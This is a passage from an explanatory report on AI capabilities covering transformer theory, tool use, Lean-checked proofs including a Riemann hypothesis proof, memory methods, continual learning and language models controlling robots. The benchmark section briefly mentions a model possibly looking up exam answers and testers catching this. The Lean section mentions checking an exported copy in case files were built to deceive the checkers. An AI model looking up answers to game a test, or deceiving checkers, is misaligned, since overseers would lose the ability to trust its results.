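The middle term is the class of problems that transformers can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens. The left half means that whatever an ordinary computer can do in $t(n)$ steps, some transformer can do by writing $t(n)$ tokens. The right half means that an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer in roughly $t(n)^2 + n^2$ steps. If $t(n)$ can be any polynomial, such as $n^3$, both ends are polynomial too, so the middle class is exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A number of tokens proportional to $n$ is enough for transformers to solve every problem that can be solved by reading the input once with a fixed amount of memory, including the cups problem.

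So a model can overcome the first limitation predicted by theory by writing out its intermediate steps, without tools. But these results only show that some setting of the weights can do this. Training may not produce that setting, and a model that could in principle track the cups may still write down a wrong order halfway through the list.

### Memory and universal computation

A model can write out intermediate work only until its context window is full. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) starts from this limit. A model that always gives the same output for the same input and can read only a bounded amount of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. It therefore can't run every algorithm on inputs of every size. But the number of states can be enormous. With 100,000 possible tokens,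 a window of a million tokens can be filled in $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ different ways. A laptop is also a finite automaton in this sense, and the limit doesn't matter in ordinary use.

Schuurmans removed the limit by attaching a memory that the model could read from and write to. He had the model simulate $U_{15,2}$, a very small universal Turing machine, which can run any program given enough time and storage. The machine has 15 internal states and a tape of cells that each hold one of two symbols. At each step it reads the current cell, looks up the combination of state and symbol in a table, writes a symbol, moves one cell along and enters a new state. In the simulation, the outside memory held the tape and a prompt for each state. The language model, Flan-U-PaLM with 540 billion weights, read the prompt and the current symbol and output what to do next. A simple program then stored the result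 and fetched the next prompt. Because there are only 30 combinations of state and symbol, Schuurmans could confirm that the model handled all of them correctly. He didn't need to change any of the model's weights.

That simple program did some of the computing, which weakens the result. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), a follow-up by Schuurmans and colleagues, points this out and does without the added memory. Instead, the context window slides along a string of text. The model reads the start of the string and adds its output to the end, which the window reaches later. This arrangement corresponds to a Lag system, an old model of computation already known to be universal. The researchers built a universal Lag system with 2,027 rules, and a single prompt got Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply every rule correctly.

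The follow-up concludes that universality does not require additions such as memory, whatever their practical benefits. That is true of a separate memory device, but the text string then holds the data that a database would have held. Because the string can grow without limit, something outside the context window has to store it.

Neither result is much evidence of intelligence. A universal machine can run any program it is given, but universality doesn't help it find the right program, which is the hard part. A trivially simple circuit can look up one of 30 cases in a table. If Flan-U-PaLM had simulated a Turing machine running a chess program, it would have played good chess, though extremely slowly, and its skill would have been the work of whoever wrote the program.

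The proofs also need every step to be right. A model that gets each step right 99.99 percent of the time has about a 0.0045 percent chance of completing 100,000 steps without a mistake. For long computations, the model would do far better to write a program and have an ordinary computer run it.

### Checkers

A calculator or code interpreter produces answers. Other tools only judge them: a test suite runs a program and reports which tests failed, and a compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. For difficult problems, judging tools may be the more valuable kind, because they let a system use a model that is usually wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the checker accepts only correct attempts, the chance of having at least one success after $n$ attempts is

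$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1 percent and 500 attempts, this comes to 99.3 percent. Without a checker, the same 500 attempts would be nearly useless, since nobody could tell which handful were right. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that lacks the key idea may fail every time, so a checker helps only if the model can already succeed occasionally. The checker also has to check the right thing, since a program can pass all its tests and still do the wrong job if the tests are poor.

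Mathematics has the strictest checkers. Lean is a programming language for writing a theorem and every step of its proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this took about eleven days. By November the company's newer models could do it in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The comparison is rough, because running time also depends on how many copies of a model work at once. But the kernel did the same kind of checking both times, so most of the speed-up presumably came from something other than the checker.

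### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, lie on a single vertical line, apart from a well-understood set. The positions of the zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written.

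Alpöge chose the direction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he describes starting from a simplified version of the problem where two quite different ideas worked together. He then guided the search to the corresponding situation in the real problem. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

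After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His example involves theta lifts, which convert functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The proof applies them in a chain. For a certain weighted sum over prime powers up to $X$, Claude suggested making the chain $\sqrt{X}$ lifts long, so that its length grows with the sum. Alpöge expected this line to astonish other mathematicians. He and Claude also wrote the Lean code together.

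The importance of Alpöge's guidance is hard to measure, but there is some evidence besides his own account. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this proof, unlike other recent results from AI, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. In August, Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude failed but found a new result about the zeta function, wrote it up, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The contrast with November suggests that guidance helped but doesn't prove it, because the model may have improved in between, and Alpöge and Claude could by then build on the results published in October.

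Lean provided a reason to believe the proof, though it contributed none of the mathematical ideas. Experts couldn't follow the outline in the announcement, and one told Quanta Magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the separate checks needed to certify the proof, even with a mechanical checker. The hypothesis first had to be stated correctly, because a flawless proof can prove the wrong theorem. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement that experts had examined long before. Dozens of people confirmed that the code compiled. Two independent tools then compared the theorem that Alpöge's code proves with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. Finally, several proof checkers, written by different programmers in different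 languages, checked the proof itself. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an exported copy that couldn't run any code, in case the original files contained something designed to deceive them.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports similar checks on university computers. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separately written checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results the theorems rest on. Williams observes that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs.

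The checkers can't explain why the theorem is true. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, notes that no human has read the code through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something counts as a proof only if it gives people insight. This dispute is about what mathematics is for and doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

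People have begun working on the explanation, and models are again doing much of the work. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright.

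This case is mixed evidence on whether one model is enough. A single general model did nearly all of the technical work, without a specialised theorem-proving network. But a person chose the route, and without a checker nobody would have had reason to trust the resulting 17 million lines. Mathematics is also unusually favourable because a tool such as Lean can test success completely and mechanically, while no equivalent exists for testing whether a business plan is sound.

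### The same model with and without tools

Benchmarks give a cruder but more general measure. *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 very hard questions from many academic subjects. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on it twice, once with reasoning only and once with web search, page fetching, and code execution. To stop the model from looking up the answers, the testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam. Another model read all the transcripts, and the testers marked an answer wrong if this review found that it came from such a site. The table adds the published scores of two slightly older models.

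| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 37.5 | 45.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40.0 | 53.1 | 13.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |

Mythos Preview without tools beat Opus 4.6 with them, so two months of progress in the model raised the score on this exam more than a search engine and a code interpreter did. The gain in the last column combines the effects of tools and a form of outside memory, because in the run with tools the harness also compressed the history every 50,000 tokens and let the model continue up to three million tokens.

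The exam probably understates what search can do, since its makers wanted questions that a quick search would not answer. BrowseComp, by contrast, tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. When OpenAI introduced it in April 2025, GPT-4o got 0.6 percent right from memory and only 1.9 percent with browsing. Deep Research, an agent that OpenAI had trained to browse, got 51.5 percent. Web access helped much only when the model could plan a long search, so it is misleading to treat an agent's success as the sum of a share from the model and a share from the tools.

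### Memory without changing the weights

A tool call can bring information into the context window, but the model won't remember it next month, because its weights stay the same and each new session starts with an empty window. Suppose a customer tells a bookkeeping agent in March to make out all invoices in Swiss francs, and in July the agent has to write an invoice for the same customer in a new session. There are several ways to get the March instruction into the July window.

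**Retrieval** works like a search engine over the system's own records. The harness cuts old conversations and documents into passages, and a small neural network converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents roughly what the passage is about. In July the same network converts the new request into a vector $q$, and the harness compares it with each stored vector $d$:

$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

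It then puts the few highest-scoring passages into the context window. The method scales to millions of passages, but it finds text that resembles the request, which may not be the text that matters. A request to "bill the Keller account for June" may bring up other bills for June and miss a remark about francs. The model then confidently writes the invoice in euros, because nothing in its window indicates that anything is missing.

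With **note files**, the model chooses what to keep. For example, in March it writes "Keller: invoices in CHF" into a file, and the harness loads that file at the start of every session. This is more dependable for the few things the model writes down, and a person can open the file and correct it. But the file has to stay short enough to load, and anything the model didn't write down in March is lost. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that on its own test of long searches, automatically clearing old tool results from the context window improved performance by 29 percent, and adding a directory of notes brought the improvement to 39 percent.

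**Compression** handles a single task that is too long for the context window. When the window is nearly full, the harness prompts the model to summarize the history, replaces the history with that summary, and continues. Mythos Preview's exam run allowed 50,000 tokens per stretch and three million in total, or about 60 stretches. Each summary relies on a guess about what will matter later, and the losses add up. If a detail has a 95 percent chance of surviving each compression, it has a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty.

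An agent that repeatedly rewrites its accumulated advice to itself can lose most of it in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes this happening to an agent working through AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps. After 60 rewrites the advice was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut the advice to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent had managed with no advice. The paper proposes storing the advice as separate entries, so that the model can add or amend one without rewriting the rest.

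Larger context windows postpone these problems. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is roughly 750,000 English words, enough for several long novels but not for everything an employee reads, writes and hears in a year.

The alternative is to change the weights themselves. In its simplest form, training computes how well the model predicts the new material and moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves the prediction:

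$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

where $L$ measures the error and $\eta$ is the size of the step. After enough steps the model answers from the new information without anything in the window to remind it. There is nothing to retrieve, so retrieval can't fail, and practice of this kind can build skills that are hard to write down in a note.

But the same weights store everything else the model has learned, and adjusting them for one purpose tends to make the model worse at others, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Nobody can correct the weights line by line, as they could a document, and removing a customer's data on request is very difficult. A model may also recall a learned fact in only one direction. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) tested GPT-4 on many celebrities and their parents. The model could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but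 could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. A model that has such a fact in its context window can use it in both directions.

### Does borrowed memory count?

Whether notes and retrieval can substitute for learning matters a great deal for definitions of general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper tests for this with ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 percent of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.

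Long-term memory storage means learning new information from recent experience and reliably retaining it. That includes linking unrelated pieces of information, applying a user's corrections from then on without being reminded, learning a procedure well enough to carry it out on cue, and remembering both the gist of a story and the exact wording of a text. GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero on memory storage. They each got 4 of the 10 points on retrieval, because they fluently recalled what they had learned in training but also invented facts.

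Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual remedies "capability contortions", meaning that they use a strong ability to cover for a missing one. A long context window, for example, uses working memory in place of long-term memory. This takes a lot of computation, makes it harder for the model to pick out what is relevant, and can't hold weeks of experience. In their view, retrieval hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably reach what is already in its weights, and it has no lasting record of its own experience that it can update. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the weights as experience comes in.

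The obvious reply is that people also rely on tools and outside memory. Accountants use ledgers, surgeons use checklists, and hardly anyone remembers phone numbers any more. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, while another character, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on that street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Their conditions include that the notebook is always at hand and that Otto trusts it automatically. A note file that the harness loads into every session arguably meets these conditions, but a retrieval system that misses the remark about Swiss francs does not.

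The reply works better for facts than for skills. Henry Molaison, a patient who lost the ability to form new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, practised tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He got better over three days, though each day he didn't remember having done it before. Practice had changed something in his brain, which can't happen in a model with fixed weights. With good notes, the model can follow a better procedure on the hundredth attempt, as *EvoTER*'s agent does with its library of skills, but it has to read the procedure again each time.

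If every ability is weighted equally, a system that can retain nothing could still score 90 percent. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent, and describes long context windows and retrieval as ways to "fake persistence". He also objects that a model takes each test only once, so the score doesn't distinguish an ability that lasts from one that disappears after a delay. This objection suggests a fairer test than asking where the memory is stored. The whole system would do a job for several weeks, and evaluators would measure whether it made fewer mistakes at the end than at the start. It could use its notes throughout, as human employees do.

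### Learning during use

*CL-bench* (February 2026) tests how well models learn from material in their context window. Its 1,899 tasks depend on 500 long documents containing material that can't have been in the models' training data, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a made-up product. GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks without the documents and 23.7 percent with them. The second figure was the best result of the ten models tested, which averaged 17.2 percent. The scoring is strict, since an answer must meet all of a task's criteria (about 17 on average), and stronger models have appeared since. Still, all the necessary information was in the window, so better storage or retrieval would not have helped with these failures.

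Other experiments change the weights while the model works. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (January 2026) gave an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, a single hard problem with an automatic score and trained it by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Training ran for 50 rounds of 512 attempts each and cost a few hundred dollars per problem. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question about dividing a range of whole numbers into two sets, the system lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also wrote programs for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier ones. The model does learn as it works, but this again relies on a checker, since each attempt needs a score. It isn't long-term memory, because the aim is one good solution and the adjusted weights have no further use once the system has found it.

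The main obstacle to lasting changes is forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) tests a network that includes a large table of memory slots. Training on new facts changes only the slots that respond to those facts much more than to ordinary text. The researchers taught the model the same new facts in three ways, then retested it on general questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 89 percent after ordinary training of all the weights, 71 percent after LoRA (a common method that trains a small add-on), and 11 percent with the memory slots.

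*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (January 2026) connects the two kinds of memory by moving information from a model's context window into its weights. One copy of the model is given a worked example in its context window, and a second copy attempts the task without it. Training then moves the second copy's answers closer to those the first copy would give. The trained model forgets less than it would after ordinary training on the same examples.

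At least one product already learns from use, in a limited way. In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor said that several times a day it retrains the model that suggests the next edit, rewarding suggestions that users accept. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 percent more often. But the training pools data from all users, and everyone gets the same weights. If one programmer always rejects a certain style, the model barely changes. Learning that preference in the weights would require a separate set of adjustments for each user, while recording it in a note file takes far fewer resources.

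## Can a language model act through sensors and a robot body?

A language model can use a robot as a tool, just as it can use a search engine, but a robot is much harder to use because its situation can change before the next command arrives. A robot dog that has lost its balance, for example, keeps falling until its legs receive the right command.

### The argument from embodiment

Some researchers hold that general intelligence requires sensing the world and acting in it. One reason given is that a system must learn by dealing with objects before it can really understand what words refer to or how objects behave. Another is that general intelligence includes practical ability, so a system that can't cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen doesn't have it, whatever the system understands.

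Stevan Harnad argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) that at least some symbols need a connection to the senses. His example was someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that evolution took far longer to produce animals that move and perceive than to get from those animals to language, so he expected reasoning to be fairly simple for a system that could already cope with its surroundings. His robots kept no detailed map of a room because they could sense the room again.

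The usual reply is that people have recorded much of what they learned through their bodies. People blind from birth know a good deal about how colours relate to one another, mostly from what others say. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) similarly reports that the internal representations of colour words in models trained only on text partly match how alike the colours look to people. Many models now also train on images, which gives them much more to learn from than the definitions in Harnad's dictionary. When the records lack something, a model can use a camera or a robot, or pay a person to do the job.

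Records capture some parts of physical work better than others, though. A video of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard they grip the lid, and few people could write it down. So if the reply is right, robot experiments should show that a model trained on records does well at the parts of physical work that people describe and film, and worse where success depends on force and touch.

The claim about ability depends more on how general intelligence is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills and touch out of *A Definition of AGI* because they want to measure mental rather than physical ability. This seems reasonable, since paralysis doesn't make a person less intelligent. But if general intelligence is defined as the ability to do economically valuable work, much of that work is physical, and a system confined to a computer can't do it.

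### A planner that calls a robot controller

Google researchers built an early link between a language model and a robot in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). Their system, SayCan, had a fixed list of skills, such as picking up a sponge. For each skill $k$, the language model estimated how useful it would be as the next step in following an instruction $i$. A second network, trained on robot data, estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it in its current situation $s$. The system chose the skill with the highest product:

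$$p_{\text{useful}}(k \mid i) \times p_{\text{success}}(k \mid s)$$

A language model might suggest using a vacuum cleaner on a spilled drink. If there isn't one within reach, the second factor, the estimated chance that the robot can carry out the action, is close to zero, so the robot goes for the sponge instead.

*RT-2* (2023), also from Google, dropped the fixed list. Its developers divided each component of an arm's movement, such as how far to move left or how far to rotate, into 256 steps, so that a short string of numbers could describe a movement. They then trained a model that already handled images and text to output these strings. A model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements is called a vision-language-action model.

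*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), by the Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind, adds a planner that directs such a model. The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning), takes in images and text and has extra training in spatial reasoning and in judging how far a task has progressed. It divides the task into steps and uses the action model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, as one of its tools.

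Suppose the user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With the user's permission, the orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and chooses which clothes to take. It then sends the action model an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage." The action model breaks this into steps of a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe. Before moving, it may also write itself a note about moving the gripper to the left. Meanwhile, the orchestrator checks the camera images and moves on to the next item only once they show the jacket in the suitcase.

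The team compared this system with two simpler ones on eight long tasks, using two kinds of two-armed robot. The action model alone made at most 44 percent progress on a task, with partial credit for completed steps. The full system often came close to 80 percent. The other comparison kept the action model but replaced the orchestrator with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model without the extra training, and the team sorted the failures by cause:

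| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator (%) | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as orchestrator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5 | 9 |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6 | 4 |
| Action model failed to carry out the step | 13 | 9 |
| Total | 44.5 | 22 |

Most of the improvement came from better planning. The action model also failed less, although both systems used the same one, perhaps because better instructions are easier to carry out.

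Planning ability accounts for only part of the gap between 44 and 80 percent. Some tasks required a web search, for instance to find which foods on a table suit a vegetarian with a nut allergy, and the orchestrator could call a search engine. The action model is also smaller, and its developers optimised it mainly for producing movements.

Another of the team's results bears on the argument from embodiment. They trained one action model on data from three different robots, including a humanoid called Apollo. Apollo could then do things that appeared only in the other robots' data, such as opening a wardrobe. So a robot can learn a physical skill from the experience of a different body, though in this case another robot had to perform the skill first.

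*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the next version, released in July 2026. Its action model controls a humanoid's whole body, while earlier ones controlled only the upper body, so Apollo 2 can walk to a table, pick up a watering can, and carry it to a shelf. The planner is still a separate model. It handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and it can now plan the next step while the robot is moving. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planner finds the moment when something happens in a video, such as a cup becoming full, with 91.3 percent accuracy. Judging progress remains difficult, however, and the planner assigns a video frame to the correct one of five stages of completion only 57.4 percent of the time.

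In November DeepMind released a new action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, and tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in order for assembly, with a 96 percent success rate. An ER model kept track of the workflow, and the action model moved the arms and hands. DeepMind hasn't disclosed how many attempts the figure covers or how fast the robot worked. In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 宋 (2026) quotes the head of Apptronik as crediting a few weeks of additional training.

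### Connecting general models to robots

DeepMind trained its models for robots, but Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested general chat models that had not been trained to control them. Their study, *Claude plays robotics*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, covered twelve models from several companies and a range of bodies. The simplest were simulated toys, such as a pendulum to balance and a one-legged hopper. The other simulated bodies were a four-legged robot with 12 joints (the Unitree Go2), a humanoid with 29 joints (the Unitree G1), and an arm with seven joints that did kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The researchers also used a real Go2 in their office.

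They connected the models to these bodies in four ways.

| Control method | What the model produces | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Forces for the motors, or small movements of the arm's gripper, one step at a time | Mostly failed |
| Code | A Python program that reads the sensors and drives the motors by itself | Good balance on four legs, weak on two |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward, a small network and a training schedule, which produce a new controller | Usually worse than code |
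| Pretrained policy | Commands to an existing controller, such as a walking speed and direction | Simple navigation and many kitchen tasks |

Language models are currently too slow to control a robot's legs directly. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced 0.2 to 0.4 a second even without extended reasoning. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while the model worked. Even then, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced through direct control but could not get it to stand up. No model got the humanoid up from the floor by any method the researchers tried.

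Writing code gets around the speed problem because the model does its slow work once, and the program then runs as fast as the robot requires. Several models wrote programs that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test allowed. The models might have partly relied on memory, since programs for balancing a pendulum are common in training data. To check, the researchers invented a pinball game in which flippers keep a ball in the air. On this game and the pendulum, newer models were hardly better than older ones at the first attempt, but they improved much more after seeing what had gone wrong.

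The arm doesn't need to balance and can wait, so the researchers didn't pause it. Success rates under direct control still ranged from 0 to 5.5 percent. Each model made 200 attempts, and the best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 11 times. Newer models got further before failing, more often reaching the right object and grasping it.

Much of the models' difficulty was in working out where things were. When the researchers gave them a cursor they could move over the camera image to identify the object at any point and its distance, Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 percent. Coloured depth maps, which give the same kind of information for the whole image, made little difference. The most useful aid for the walking robot was a compass reading in degrees.

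The researchers also replaced the pictures with detailed written descriptions. Older Claude models did better with the text, and newer ones did slightly worse. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that an agent loses information when everything has to pass through symbols. Here, the loss seems to have become noticeable only once the models were good enough at using pictures.

In eleven navigation tasks, a pretrained policy controlled the legs and the models only had to choose a speed and direction. Mythos Preview again had the best average score, 54 out of 100. The models could search for an object and walk to it but often lost track of where they were. On the real robot, Opus 4.6 detected a small bin slightly left of centre in its camera view but judged the way clear, walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast headed for a table reflected in a glass door,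 and the researchers had to stop the robot. No model walked a full loop of the office corridors.

### When supervision makes a robot worse

For the arm, the pretrained policy was MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. At every step it proposed a movement, which the language model could accept, change or replace. All the language models did far better this way than when they controlled the arm directly, but worse than MolmoAct alone.

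A simple calculation shows how easily this can happen. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the policy would complete by itself, $r$ the share of its failures that the supervisor repairs, and $b$ the share of its successes that the supervisor spoils. Supervision changes the success rate by

$$(1-p)\,r - p\,b$$

If the policy succeeds 90 percent of the time and the supervisor turns a tenth of its successes into failures, the supervisor has to repair nine tenths of the policy's own failures to keep the success rate at 90 percent. A supervisor that is good at recognising mistakes can still lower the success rate if the policy rarely makes any. Mythos Preview, the strongest model in most of the other tests, did worse here than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode the policy too often.

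When $p$ is zero, the supervisor cannot lower the success rate. Berman and colleagues tested this case with three new kitchen tasks that MolmoAct could not complete alone. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 completed some of them, and Mythos Preview completed a substantial share. The two oldest Claude models accepted the policy's movements about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, which suggests that they weren't judging the movements at all. Each model had only 36 attempts, so the exact ranking means little, but any success was more than the policy could achieve alone.

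The language model greatly improved performance in DeepMind's system but usually worsened it in Anthropic's. The two results are compatible. DeepMind's orchestrator chooses the next step and judges the outcome, but leaves the movements to the action model. Anthropic's supervisor could change every movement, and its tasks were so short that there was little to plan. Together, the results suggest that the language model should make the decisions that take seconds or minutes, and should intervene in individual movements only when the policy is clearly failing.

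### The models of late 2026

The newest models in Anthropic's study were Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4, and later ones have done much better. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth version was very good.

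机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) collects other early trials of the same model, which apparently had no special training for robots. In some of them, Astra specified where the gripper should go, and ordinary software calculated the joint movements. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. This is roughly the pattern to expect if a model learns from records, because fitting the piece depends on feeling how it sits against the edge. When somebody had Astra control a walking robot's legs directly at 50 commands a second, it failed after five seconds because it was too slow.

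Two tests of language models in robots have produced scores that may not be directly comparable. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), from the company Andon Labs, the best model scored 40 percent and people scored 95 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

*Butter-Bench* tested models on a real robot vacuum cleaner. Its tasks were all parts of delivering a packet of butter, such as finding the package and waiting for the person to confirm they had taken it. The robot had no arms, and the models gave it high-level commands, such as to rotate or drive to a position. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, ahead of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, despite the latter's extra training for robots. DeepMind had compared its planner with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the two findings don't contradict each other,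 but *Butter-Bench* shows that a stronger general model can outperform one specially trained for robots.

Artificial Analysis tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1 robot with three-fingered hands. Each model got five practice episodes at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. The test then used ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 of its 100 test episodes.

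The two tests differ in the robot, the tasks, the commands, the amount of practice, whether the world was real or simulated, and even what was hard. So the rise from 40 to 61 doesn't measure a year's progress, and the 95 percent for people isn't a target for GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of the difficulty in *Butter-Bench* was moving about and keeping track of a person. In the humanoid test, every model passed every navigation episode, and most of the difficulty was in using the hands. Across all the models, 90 attempts to load a dishwasher left a total of five dishes in the rack, and no model both got a piece of laundry into the washing machine and finished the task.

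Repeating one test on successive models gives a better idea of progress. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports results on Ember-0, the company XDOF's set of 16 tasks for real two-armed robots, with each task repeated 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent. The new model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, and no model had managed the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts. Text describes soft materials poorly, so whatever is missing from the records evidently doesn't put such tasks permanently out of reach.

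General models may now outperform models designed for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second in its index of robot benchmarks, above every dedicated robot-control architecture. Playground sells robot evaluations, and it says that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved and the robots are still slow. But the ranking is hard to reconcile with the view that a system must learn from a body before it can do anything useful with one. It fits the reply from records better, at least when the robot's own software controls the joints.

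### Could one network do both jobs?

Planning and movement don't seem to require different kinds of network. DeepMind built both its planner and its action model from Gemini, and the action model already does some planning. In one demonstration, a water bottle slipped out of a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left. The action model, running without the planner, then generated text about picking up the bottle with the left hand.

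*π0.5* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, uses one model to plan and to move the robot. When told to clean a bedroom, the model first writes the next subtask as text, such as picking up a pillow, and then produces the movements for it. A smaller group of its weights specialises in movement, somewhat like an expert in a mixture-of-experts model. The robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data.

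Learning about the physical world doesn't have to make a model worse at other tasks. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 averaged 73.8 on three general tests of science, programming and understanding images, compared with 73.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.5, so size made more difference than the special training did.

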